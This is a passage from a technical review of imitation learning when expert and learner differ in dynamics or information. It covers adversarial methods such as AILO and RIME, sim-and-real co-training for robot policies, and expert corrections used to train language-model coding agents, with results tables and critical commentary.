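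Their method, AILO, first trains a network to recognise steps that resemble the expert's. The network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, but only on steps from the recording. Its errors are small near those steps and larger elsewhere, and AILO converts the error into a score between 0 and 1. Next, a policy called the advisor learns, for each state in the recording, which action in the learner's simulator produces the step with the highest score. On the grid, the advisor moves to a square next to the one that the expert reached. The expert's states and the advisor's actions form new demonstrations that are valid under the learner's physics, and the learner imitates these by the usual adversarial method. In practice, AILO trains the advisor and learner simultaneously, and reweights the learner's experience to avoid resetting the simulator to the expert's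 states.

The advisor can't replace the learner because it has learned nothing about states outside the recording. On a cheetah with doubled joint friction, the advisor earned 27 per cent of the expert's score, while the learner earned 82 per cent.

The advisor also plans only one step ahead, so it would not save the braking car. When the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, driving on reproduces the expert's next state exactly, even on the wet road. The advisor would therefore keep driving until 30 m and then brake, and the car would crash as before. A substitute expert helps only if the original expert's path is still worth staying close to.

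Gangwani and colleagues tested AILO on the same four bodies and a humanoid, in simulators with doubled mass, halved gravity or doubled joint friction. The learner had only 50 recorded steps, or 1,000 for the humanoid. They also trained a learner on the true reward in each altered simulator to estimate what was achievable there. The table shows the results at half gravity as a percentage of the expert's score at normal gravity.

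| Body | GAIfO | I2L | AILO | Learner with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 52 | 48 | 63 | 78 |
| Walker | 86 | 76 | 81 | 93 |
| Hopper | 70 | 70 | 84 | 86 |
| Ant | 3 | 13 | 2 | 75 |
| Humanoid | 18 | 45 | 26 | 32 |

The final column helps distinguish poor imitation from a hard task. On the humanoid, the learner with the true reward reached only 32 per cent of the expert's score, so AILO's 26 per cent reflects a hard task more than poor imitation. I2L scored higher than 32, so the "achievable" score is not a true ceiling, and a recording can sometimes guide training better than the reward does. On the ant at half gravity, the learner with the true reward reached 75 per cent and no imitator got above 13, so there is evidently a good way of walking that the imitators failed to find. On the walker with stiff joints, the learner with the true reward reached 113 per cent, so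 an imitator that only matched the expert would still have fallen short of the achievable score.

These results also weaken the earlier case for I2L. In the 2020 paper, GAIfO at half gravity earned 20 per cent of the expert's score on the cheetah, 48 per cent on the walker and 45 per cent on the hopper. In the 2022 paper it earned 52, 86 and 70 per cent, matching or beating I2L. The two papers used different experts and recordings, but the later one also ran GAIfO with a regularised classifier and the same reinforcement learning code as AILO, so part of I2L's original lead may have come from a weak baseline.

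Gangwani and colleagues count AILO as best or joint best in seven of the 15 combinations of body and change, I2L in five, GAIfO in three and VAIL, another adversarial method, in one. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. They conclude that a single approach may not be enough, and the results support this conclusion better than they support any ranking of the methods.

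### Discarding demonstrations the learner cannot follow

Another strategy is to leave the demonstrations unchanged and choose among them. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) consider a large collection in which some demonstrators perform the task poorly and others have different bodies from the learner's. They weight each demonstration by the product of a feasibility score and an optimality score, and the learner sees demonstrations in proportion to their weights.

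To compute feasibility, the learner first acts at random in its simulator, and a network is trained on the results to predict which action leads from one state to another. The learner then starts from a demonstration's first state and tries to follow the demonstration. At each step, the network picks the action that should take the learner from its current state to the demonstrator's next state. The average distance between the demonstration and the attempt is rescaled to a score from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the learner followed closely. The rescaling allows for the network's own errors, so slightly inaccurate predictions do not count against a demonstration.

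The optimality score compares a demonstration's total reward η with η_best, the highest total among feasible demonstrations that start nearby:

w = exp( −(η − η_best)² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how harshly the score treats a shortfall. The comparison with nearby starts matters in a task such as driving to a goal. A car that starts one step away earns more than a car that starts far off, however well the second one drives, and without the correction the method would discard the hard starts and learn only the easy ones.

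In the wet-road example, weighting demonstrations by feasibility would help where closeness to the expert could not, because it would favour cautious drivers, provided the collection contains some. A learner following the original dry-road demonstration matches it until 30 m before the obstacle, then diverges because it can't slow down as fast. If another dry-road driver braked lightly from 56 m, the wet-road learner could follow that recording by braking hard and stop in time. However, the score averages the learner's distance from the recording over the whole run, so if the recording begins a kilometre before the obstacle, a divergence in the last 30 m that causes a crash will barely lower the score.

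Cao and Sadigh tested the method on simulated bodies with different limits on movement. In one task, one single-joint arm could rotate only clockwise and another only anticlockwise, so for some targets one arm should stay still while the other turns. In another task, a three-link swimmer had either its front or its back joint locked. Each test used 1,000 demonstrations. For the swimmer, the ant and a robot arm, only ten of these came from an expert with the learner's own body. Half of the rest were clumsy runs in that body, and half were expert runs in another. The weighted learner achieved higher returns than plain GAIL and three methods that handle only clumsiness or only altered dynamics. It performed worse when either score was removed.

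The main experiments don't include a learner trained on the ten matching demonstrations alone, so they don't show how much a learner gained from experts with a different body. They do show that the weights can help a learner cope with bad data.

### Which states are close together

I2L, AILO and the feasibility score all depend on some measure of distance between states. Raw distance can be misleading, since two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in space but may be a long walk apart. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a learned distance. The learner first collects 10,000 pairs of successive states by acting at random. A network uses these pairs to learn to represent each state as a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists reflects how readily one state leads to the other. The learner then matches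 the expert's steps in this representation. With a single expert recording and unaltered physics, it averaged 99 on four bodies, on a scale where the experts score between about 88 and 117. Without the learned representation, it averaged 74. On the ant, it scored 91 with the representation and 41 without it.

Yang and colleagues also added random noise to the learner's actions, which range from −1 to 1, while the demonstrations came from a simulator without noise. The average score fell from 95.8 without noise to 92.3 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, and to 46.2 at 0.5. At 0.5, the hopper was almost unaffected, scoring 107.9, while the ant's score dropped to −12.9. (The ant's score without noise in this test, 80.56 ± 13.09, is identical to its score in the main results for a rival method, DiffAIL, so one of the two may be a copying error.) The method therefore tolerates moderate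 noise, but such noise leaves the average effect of an action roughly unchanged, so it is a gentler test than a lasting change in gravity.

### Experts in several simulators

In each of these experiments, the learner practises in one altered simulator, but often nobody knows in advance what physics the finished system will meet. In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) first trained a variant of GAIL in one simulator. The policy's score dropped steeply in tests as gravity or mass moved further from its training value. They then gave the learner demonstrations from experts in several simulators, each with different gravity, but still let it practise in only one. This helped, but not enough, so their method, RIME, has the learner practise in all of the experts' simulators.

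With N simulators and an expert in each, RIME trains N² classifiers, one for every pairing of a simulator with an expert. At each step, the learner's reward comes from the classifier that gives it the lowest similarity score to the corresponding expert, so the learner can't get a high reward by copying one expert perfectly and ignoring the others. OMME, a similar method, selects the least-matched expert once per simulator instead of once per step.

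Chae and colleagues argue that matching occupancy measures is unsafe in this setting, because a mixture of measures from several environments need not determine a policy. This argument is doubtful, because if a single policy produced the mixture, dividing the weight on each state-action pair by the total weight on its state recovers that policy. The difficulty is that the experts follow different policies, so there may be no single policy that produces the same mixture.

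In one test, the experts acted at 50 and 150 per cent of normal gravity, and Chae and colleagues tested the learner at 21 gravity values across that range, including both ends. The table gives the mean score over those values, then the worst score.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,269 / 3,712 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
| OMME | 2,020 / 1,354 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,788 / 2,715 |
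| GAIL on pooled demonstrations | 1,798 / 959 | 3,287 / 1,257 | 3,689 / 2,998 | 3,614 / 2,857 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 971 / 313 | 1,300 / −18 | 2,334 / 1,989 |

RIME's advantage is largest in the worst case. On the walker, pooled GAIL has a respectable average but falls to 1,257 at its worst value of gravity, while RIME never drops below 4,261. Behaviour cloning does badly throughout, as expected of a method that averages conflicting demonstrations. On the hopper, adding a third expert at normal gravity lowered cloning's mean from 1,130 to 799 but raised RIME's from 2,887 to 3,164.

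RIME produces a single policy that doesn't measure gravity, so the policy has to behave in a way that suits the whole range. Such behaviour evidently exists for running and hopping. It also exists for the car, since braking at 56 m is safe on both roads, but RIME has no reward that favours this choice. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, the dry-road expert drives on, while the wet-road expert would already be braking. The learner is penalised equally for differing from either expert, although one mistake delays the car by a few seconds and the other causes a crash.

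### Teachers who see more than their students

In the experiments on altered physics, the expert and learner perceive the same quantities. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead keeps the physics fixed and gives the expert, called the teacher, information that the learner, or student, lacks. A teacher that can read a simulator's internal state is much easier to train than one that works from camera images.

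The simplest task, Corners, shows why imitation fails. An agent starts in the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 steps to reach one corner, which the simulator picks at random. The teacher sees which corner it is and walks straight there. The student sees only its own position and its previous move, so the teacher seems to choose among four directions at random. The best the student can do by imitation is to pick a direction at random and follow it to the end, which succeeds a quarter of the time. If it reaches the wrong corner, it is stuck, because the teacher's runs all end at the right corner and none shows what to do next.

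In a second task, TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the cells around it while the student sees only the three in front, so the student has to turn and look before it moves. The teacher never needs to turn, so its demonstrations can't teach the student to do so. The third task, CollectHealth, has much richer observations. The success rates are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
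|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Student: behaviour cloning | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| Student: DAgger | 38 | 15 | 84 |
| Student: COSIL | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Student: SITT | 37 | 74 | 49 |
| Student: RAIL | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Student: reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100 | 100 | 78 |

Behaviour cloning scores 24 per cent in Corners, almost exactly what guessing would give. DAgger corrects covariate shift, but the teacher's answers still depend on information the student can't see. COSIL rewards the student both for succeeding at the task and for agreeing with the teacher, and these aims conflict. In Corners and TunnelVision, a student with no teacher does better than students trained with any of these methods.

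To check whether unequal information had caused the failures, Mammadov and colleagues repeated the training with students that received the same information as the teacher. All four methods then matched or nearly matched the teacher. This is stronger evidence than the original failures, because the experiment changed only the students' information and kept the task, teacher and algorithms the same.

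SITT and RAIL both change the teacher. SITT penalises it for actions that the student finds hard to imitate, which lowers the teacher's success rate to between 93 and 95 per cent. RAIL instead limits the information available to the teacher. Two encoders translate the teacher's and the student's views into a common code. Training makes the codes for two views of the same state similar and the codes for different states dissimilar. Only information present in both views helps, so the teacher's private information is discarded. The teacher then learns its policy from the code alone, and the student runs the same policy with its own encoder. In Corners, a separate network predicted the target corner from the teacher's code with 25.4 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent for guessing, but predicted the agent's position perfectly. A teacher that can't see the target has to search for it, which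 is the behaviour the student needs to learn.

This depends on not training the encoders on the teacher's reward. When Mammadov and colleagues let policy training adjust the encoders, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell from 100 to 28 per cent. The teacher's private information had returned to the encoders' output because it was useful for the task.

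RAIL needs both views of every state during training, and a teacher that researchers can retrain. A simulator and a simulated teacher provide these easily. But researchers can't retrain a human driver to stop understanding a pedestrian's gesture, and RAIL can't use stored recordings of that driver.

### What the experimenter controls

Locomotion is a lenient test of mismatch. Moving the way an ant walks at normal gravity usually earns some reward at another gravity too, and most of these methods work by keeping the learner similar to the expert. None of the standard tasks is like the wet road, where the expert's ordinary states are the dangerous ones. The ant at half gravity may come closest, and every imitator in the 2022 comparison did badly on it.

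The experimenter also knows which parameter changed, and usually changes only one. RIME relies on this knowledge when it places experts at the two ends of the range. Chae and colleagues also varied gravity and mass together, with four experts at the corners of the range. On the hopper, RIME's worst score over that range was 2,431, against 712 for pooled GAIL. They conjecture that experts at the corners would also be enough with more parameters, but the number of corners doubles with each added parameter. Ten uncertain parameters would need 1,024 experts and about a million classifiers, or 1,024 larger classifiers if those for each simulator share their weights. On a worn machine, friction, mass and play in the joints all change at once, and nobody may know which of them matter.

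The expert and learner also share a state space in these experiments. A knee angle means the same thing before and after gravity changes, so the distance between an expert's state and a learner's state is easy to define. Even in Cao and Sadigh's experiments, where one robot arm has seven working joints and the other has three, the second is the same arm with some joints locked. A human hand and a two-fingered gripper don't share a state space, so someone has to decide which hand positions correspond to which gripper positions before using any of these methods.

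Finally, the experimenter can score every imitator with the true reward. This reveals failures that the imitation objective might hide, and it also helps during development. Gangwani and colleagues tuned their baselines by grid search, trying many settings and keeping the best, which requires a way to measure performance. A practitioner without a reward would have to choose settings by how closely the learner resembles the expert, which is a poor guide once the physics has changed. Cao and Sadigh's method also needs the total reward, or someone's estimate of it, for every demonstration.

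## Robot experiments that mix simulated and real demonstrations

In the altered simulators, the learner usually had only demonstrations recorded under other physics. A robotics laboratory can often do better, because it can record a few demonstrations on the real robot and generate thousands more in a simulator. Co-training uses both sets to train a single policy by behaviour cloning, with the loss

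L = α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_sim

L_target is the cloning error on demonstrations from the deployment environment, which roboticists call the target, and L_sim is the error on simulated demonstrations. The mixing ratio α sets how much the target demonstrations count. Pooling the two sets without reweighting makes α equal to the target's share of the data, which is 2.4 per cent for 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations. At α = 0.5, each real demonstration counts 40 times as much as each simulated one.

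Adding simulated demonstrations to real ones often helps real robots a great deal. *Physical AI* describes a co-training experiment on six real tasks, with a robot arm and a humanoid, in which average success rose from 45 to 83 per cent. Such results are the strongest evidence against a strict rule that all demonstrations must come from the deployment environment, since under that rule adding simulated ones could only do harm.

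### Pushing a block across a table

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) thoroughly studied one task, in which a robot arm with a cylindrical finger pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position. The policy receives the finger's position and images from two cameras. It is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a short sequence of actions remains, in this case the next positions for the finger. A human operator steered the robot for the real demonstrations, while a planning algorithm produced the simulated ones, so the two sets differ in both expert and environment.

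Wei and colleagues combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones at a range of mixing ratios. Policies trained on the real data alone succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 of 20 trials, respectively. The best policies trained on both kinds of data succeeded in 14 trials with 10 real demonstrations and in 19 with 50. With 150, adding simulated data made the results slightly worse, but by less than the margin of error.

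Picking the best of several mixtures overstates the benefit of co-training, and a result like 14 successes in 20 trials has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture tested beat real data alone, so picking the best one can't explain the improvement. Success fell almost abruptly as α approached zero, which suggests that even a small share of real data matters a lot. Mixing the data also worked better than training on simulated demonstrations first and real ones afterwards.

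Real trials are slow, so Wei and colleagues ran their larger experiments with a second simulator in place of the real world. The original simulator ignores momentum and has plain white light. The second has fuller physics, warm light and shadows. A human operator supplied its demonstrations. Each policy was tested in 200 trials. As the number of demonstrations from the original simulator increased, up to 4,000, success in the second simulator rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at a higher rate when the training data included more demonstrations from the second simulator.

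The second simulator also allowed an estimate of what each kind of data is worth. The error in the predicted actions fell roughly in proportion to

(simulated demonstrations)^−0.285 × (target demonstrations)^−0.587

Doubling the target demonstrations therefore cuts the error by about 33 per cent, and doubling the simulated ones cuts it by about 18 per cent. Getting the same 33 per cent cut by adding only simulated demonstrations would require about four times as many of them. These exponents come from one task and one pair of simulators, and the error appears to flatten slightly at the largest data sizes.

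Wei and colleagues think simulated demonstrations help mainly by filling gaps in the real ones. They trained a policy on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, ran it on the real robot, and looked up the training examples closest to each sequence of actions it produced. Most were real, although simulated examples outnumbered real ones ten to one. The simulated ones appeared between stretches of real ones, presumably where the robot had reached a state missing from the real demonstrations. Simulated data would then partly correct covariate shift, and its benefit would level off once the gaps were filled.

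### When a more realistic picture makes things worse

A simulator can misrepresent how the world behaves and how it looks. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call these errors the dynamics gap and the perception gap. In a perception gap, the expert and the learner may have the same information about the block, but its colour or the camera angle differs.

Wei and colleagues varied both the visual and the physics gap between their two simulators, using 50 target and 2,000 simulated demonstrations. Removing the physics gap gave a policy 15.5 per cent better than the one trained with the smallest physics gap they tested. Widening that gap further, by moving the block's centre of mass up to 6 cm from its true position, lowered performance by less. Changing colours had the smallest effect. However, colour shifts and centre-of-mass shifts have no common unit,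 so this comparison depends on which shifts the experimenters considered realistic.

Making the two simulators look identical raised success when they had the same physics but lowered it when their physics differed. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that different physics calls for different actions, and a policy can choose between them only if its input indicates which environment it is in. They call this property discernibility.

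In the braking example, suppose a simulator draws a wet road perfectly but calculates braking with the friction of a dry one. Its demonstrations show a car on a wet road braking at 30 m, while the real demonstrations show the same scene with the car braking at 56 m. Because the scenes look the same, no network can use them to determine which braking point applies. If the simulator drew the road badly, the network could learn one braking point for the crude pictures and another for the real ones.

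To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues kept the environments identical in appearance and different in physics, but gave the policy an extra input that labelled the environment. The policy's success recovered. This is the most direct evidence for discernibility, because the label restores only the information the matching images removed. They ran all of these comparisons in the second simulator, not on the real robot.

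The evidence from the real robot is less direct. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a policy's internal values whether its input was real or simulated. On four co-trained policies, probes just after the image-processing stage were right every time, as expected, since the images look different. At the last layer before the output they were still right 74 to 93 per cent of the time, so the distinction persisted almost to the choice of action. This doesn't show that physics was the reason, since a human operator and a planning algorithm also push blocks in different styles. The probes also can't assess a simulator in advance, because they need a policy already trained on real data.

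Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found the same pattern on three other tasks, again with a second simulator as the target. When the two simulators differed in the objects' mass, friction and size, success on two of the tasks was higher if the objects also looked different than if they looked similar.

They also derived why this should happen. The best diffusion policy for the mixed loss is a weighted blend of the best policy for the target data and the best policy for the simulated data. The weights depend on how close the network's representation of the current observation is to each set. If the two sets are far apart, the simulated data has no effect on the policy. If they coincide but their actions differ, the policy sometimes produces one action and sometimes the other. Co-training works between these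 extremes, where the simulated examples are close enough to guide the policy but the target examples still carry more weight. In a small artificial problem, the position of the two sets explained about half of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio explained about a fifth.

### Accurate simulators and human-like movements

The simulated demonstrations in the block-pushing study differed from real ones because the simulator was inaccurate and the expert moved unlike a person. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences, using a robot with a five-fingered hand that sorts objects by colour from a moving conveyor belt. Every co-trained policy learned from 100 real demonstrations and about 1,500 simulated ones, which came in four versions.

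The calibrated simulator used measurements of the real cameras, belt, and arm and hand responses. The uncalibrated one used tape-measured positions and manufacturers' default values. In each simulator, the movements came either from human demonstrations adapted to new object positions and belt speeds or from a motion planner that used no human examples. Liu and colleagues tested each policy on the real robot in 24 trials under the usual conditions and 26 with red light, a faster belt, new objects or all three. Only the simulated data covered the new conditions.

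| Simulated demonstrations | Usual conditions (of 24) | New conditions (of 26) | All (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Uncalibrated, planned movements | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| Uncalibrated, human-like movements | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Calibrated, planned movements | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| Calibrated, human-like movements | 23 | 20 | 43 |

Calibration raised success by 18 percentage points on average, and human-like movement raised it by 10. If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 6 to 30 points for calibration and −2 to 22 for human-like movement, so only the effect of calibration is clearly above zero. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

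This agrees with Wei and colleagues' claim that an accurate simulator makes simulated demonstrations more valuable, but it only weakly supports their emphasis on physics. Both simulators used the same object masses and the same settings for contact between hand and object. Calibration changed the arm's motion and the camera images, and Liu and colleagues note that their design cannot separate the effects of these two changes. In the new conditions, calibration added 12 successes over the four co-trained policies, and seven of those successes came under red light, where the difficulty is visual.

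The experiment can't test discernibility either, because appearance and robot control improved together. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used a video model to make the simulated images look more real. Policies trained on 25 real and 75 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 17 of 24 trials with either kind of movement, about as often as the policy trained on 100 real demonstrations (16 of 24). If some physics gap remained, discernibility predicts that the realistic images would do harm. The follow-up doesn't show whether the images did harm, because it had no matching policy trained on the original simulated images.

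Liu and colleagues also describe individual trials that resemble the gap-filling account. In one, the robot approached an object as a human operator would and missed it. It then accelerated backwards along the belt and caught the object with the planner's fast, direct motion. The real data left out the operators' failed attempts, so it contained few examples of recovery. In other trials, the robot kept moving like the planner after the grasp and never released the object. This happened mostly when the simulated data was neither calibrated nor human-like. The paper's title refers to leaving the human demonstrations when they run out and returning to them afterwards. The evidence for these two steps is a selection of trials, and an attempt to trace individual movements to real or simulated data proved unreliable.

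Co-training also helped a larger model. Liu and colleagues used a company's 2-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It succeeded in 28 of 50 trials with 100 real demonstrations, 41 with 1,000, and 45 with 100 real demonstrations plus the best simulated data. Even data from the uncalibrated simulator with planned movements raised its successes to 40. Earlier training on other robots may partly compensate for a poor simulator.

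### Making simulated and real images look alike to the network

Other research tries to remove the distinction between simulated and real observations that discernibility requires. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the co-training loss that pulls the network's representations of simulated and real observations together. The term comes from optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. The penalty for matching a simulated example to a real one grows with the distance between their representations and with the difference in the robot's pose. The network learns to reduce the total penalty, so simulated and real images of the arm in the same position end up with similar representations.

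Simulated examples far outnumber real ones, and many show situations with no real counterpart. Cheng and colleagues therefore use an "unbalanced" form of optimal transport that can leave examples unmatched. They also draw each training batch from pairs of runs in which the robot moved similarly, because a random batch might contain an arm reaching for a cube in one environment and stacking it in the other.

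They tested the method on tasks such as stacking cubes and hanging a mug, with 10 to 25 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The table gives the average success rate on the real robot, in per cent. The unfamiliar situations include object positions, shapes and textures that appear only in the simulated data. Point clouds are sets of 3D positions from a depth camera.

| Input and situation | Real only | Simulated only | Plain co-training | With alignment |
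|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, familiar | 47 | 0 | 53 | 73 |
| Images, unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Point clouds, familiar | 60 | 15 | 67 | 77 |
| Point clouds, unfamiliar | 17 | 48 | 50 | 67 |

Alignment did better than plain co-training in every row, and its largest gain was 30 percentage points, on images of unfamiliar situations. Cheng and colleagues give no error bars because each real trial takes a lot of effort.

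These gains don't contradict the discernibility result, because the two studies concern different gaps. Cheng and colleagues address only visual differences and leave differences in dynamics to future work. In their tasks, the robot grasps objects and moves them slowly, so momentum hardly matters. Their simulated demonstrations are adapted from human ones, and the same action is right in both environments. Wei and colleagues found that removing visual differences helps in this case.

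Lei and colleagues tried both ideas on a real robot, with 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task. Their two alignment methods were optimal transport and adversarial alignment, which trains the network so that a classifier can't tell its simulated representations from its real ones. They also tried an environment label, alone and together with adversarial alignment. In the combined version, the label goes in separately, so the rest of the representation can be the same for both environments. The percentages below pool three tasks with 30 trials per policy.

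| Method | Best mixing ratio for each task | All three mixing ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 28 | – |
| Plain co-training | 51 | 39 |
| Optimal transport | 48 | 39 |
| Adversarial alignment | 48 | 38 |
| Environment label | 51 | 40 |
| Label and adversarial alignment | 62 | 52 |
| The same, with blended predictions | 70 | 54 |

Alignment and the label each helped little alone but much more together. The advantage remains in the last column, which doesn't depend on picking the best mixing ratio afterwards. In the bottom row, the policy averages its prediction for the real environment with a prediction made without any label, which draws more on the simulated data. Wei and colleagues had tried the opposite adjustment, exaggerating the difference between the labelled and unlabelled predictions, and found no gain over plain co-training.

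The poor result for optimal transport is not a fair test of Cheng and colleagues' method, because Lei and colleagues left out the step that pairs similar runs. Cheng and colleagues had found that the method generalises poorly without it. The combined result still suggests that the apparent conflict can be resolved if a policy treats simulated and real images of the same situation alike when locating objects, and uses a separate label to decide how hard to push them.

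Simulated and real data can also be aligned by their consequences instead of their appearance. In *BIFROST*, Deng and Hanna (2026) record actions on the real system, then replay them in a simulator from the same starting configuration. A network learns to give the two histories similar representations and to predict the real system's reward from either one. Suppose a car that brakes at 30 m collides on a wet real road but stops safely on a dry simulated one. The network would learn to predict the collision's low reward from both histories. Deng and Hanna report successful transfer where co-training failed, with differences in both images and dynamics. However, they then train the policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator, and the method needs rewards as well as actions recorded on the real system, so it is no longer pure imitation.

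### Without any target demonstrations

The success of co-training is weak evidence that a policy can work with only simulated demonstrations. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained only on simulated demonstrations never succeeded from real images. With point clouds, which don't depend on colour or lighting, its success rate averaged 15 per cent in familiar situations and 48 per cent in unfamiliar ones (the two averages cover different sets of tasks). Plain co-training averaged 50 per cent in the unfamiliar situations, so adding real demonstrations may contribute very little where they don't cover the situation.

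*InstructMove* (2026) reports a better result with π0.5, a model that had already trained on other robot data. After further training on 2,000 simulated demonstrations and no real ones for the task, a real two-armed robot reached the object in 28 of 50 trials and lifted it in 15. Adding 200 real demonstrations raised these figures to 34 and 18. A pre-trained model can therefore do part of a task without real demonstrations of it, but because this model had earlier trained on data from real robots, the experiment doesn't fully test whether simulated demonstrations are enough.

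Co-training may start to work with only a few target demonstrations. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulated tasks, plain co-training with a single target demonstration succeeded 46 per cent of the time and their aligned version 56 per cent, while a policy trained on that demonstration alone always failed. But with five target demonstrations, plain co-training succeeded only 38 per cent of the time in familiar situations, compared with 46 per cent for a policy trained on those five alone.

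### When the two sets demand opposite actions

In all these experiments, the simulated expert does roughly the right thing. If the simulator puts a block's centre of mass in the wrong place, the simulated push is slightly wrong for the real block, but a robot that copies it still moves the block towards its goal. Wei and colleagues came closest to a real conflict when their simulated demonstrations pushed the block to a point up to 10 cm from the correct one. Success was sensitive to this shift, but most of each push still went in a useful direction.

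The braking car can't tolerate a mistake the way the robot can. Suppose drivers brake at 56 m in a few real demonstrations on the wet road, and at 30 m in many simulated ones on a dry road. The policy sees only distance and speed, and all the runs are equally long. At 56 m and 20 m/s the two sets disagree, so a cloned policy brakes there with probability α. If it doesn't brake, the car is soon a few metres closer and still doing 20 m/s. Only the simulated demonstrations contain that state, because every wet-road driver has already slowed down. In all the simulated demonstrations the driver continues to 30 m, so the policy does too. Simulated data helped the robot recover a missed object by covering states absent from the real data, but here it leads to a collision in a quarter of runs at α = 0.75.

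An environment label would resolve the choice at 56 m. But if a labelled policy brakes slightly late for any reason, it enters states for which it has no wet-road examples, and the loss doesn't determine whether it follows the label or the nearby dry-road examples. Real demonstrations in which the driver starts braking at 54 or 52 m would supply the right action for those states. Below 51 m, there is no right action to demonstrate.

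## Demonstrations for language-model agents in simulated software environments

Researchers also use imitation learning to train language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many turns by calling software tools. An agent that repairs code, for example, reads files, edits them and runs tests. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that practising on live systems is often too expensive, too risky or a threat to privacy, so agents usually practise in substitute environments.

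Their survey models such an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The state is the conversation so far plus the condition of the files, databases and services behind the tools. The agent sees only the conversation, including its own earlier calls and the tools' responses. An action is a tool call with its arguments, and the dynamics are how the tools respond and what they change. Behaviour cloning here means training the model further to make the expert's recorded text more probable. The model receives the tools' responses as input but isn't trained to produce them.

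Software agents can face a problem much like the wet-road one. Suppose an expert cancelled airline bookings with a tool that also issued the refund, but a newer version of the tool requires a second call for the refund. If both versions return only "cancelled", a learner that copies the expert will produce a conversation that matches the demonstrations exactly but leaves the customer without a refund.

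Demonstrations can come from outside the training environment because the expert used a different version of a tool or an interface with different command names and formats. A language model may also have invented the tool responses without running any tool. If a stronger model produced the demonstrations, the expert is different, but the environment may be the same.

### An expert that takes over midway

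In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied demonstrations that a stronger model gave in the learner's own environment. The agents had to find and fix bugs in software projects, a task that can take up to 80 turns. The larger of the two learners had 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

As with the car at the yellow light, the learner's own output feeds back into its input, which adds to covariate shift. Lauffer and colleagues measured this shift in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. They ran cloned learners and the expert 50 times each on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers, and calculated the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply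 until turn 30 and then kept rising. Distances between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed low, so the rise wasn't just due to runs spreading out over time. However, the distance isn't a count of errors, because, as they point out, a learner can also diverge by taking a different but reasonable approach.

DAgger, in which the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, is poorly suited to training language-model agents on software tasks. A project's unit tests can't check a single action, and restarting the expert at every turn takes a lot of compute. In an on-policy expert correction, the learner starts the task, and the expert takes over after a random number of turns, up to 30, and finishes it. A program rewrites the history in the expert's format without indicating that another model produced the earlier steps. In one run, the learner failed to find the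 bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. Lauffer and colleagues discarded runs that failed the unit tests and trained the learner only on the expert's turns in the remaining runs.

The table shows the share of bugs that the 32-billion-parameter learner fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The learner had already trained on 2,000 expert runs.

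| Further training data | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0 |
| Corrections, including the learner's part of each run | 31.8 |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4 |

In the fairest comparison, the learner trained on the equal mix of corrections and expert runs fixed 23 more bugs than the learner trained on about 2,000 expert runs alone, a relative gain of 13 per cent. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about −1 to 11 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Both learners attempted the same bugs, which probably narrows the interval, but the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. A smaller learner, with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar relative gain of 14 per cent.

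The last two rows show that a run can pass the tests and still be a poor demonstration. Some successful runs spent long stretches rereading the same files. Removing these runs, less than 4 per cent of the data, raised the success rate by 3.6 points. Training on the learner's own part of each run cancelled nearly all the benefit.

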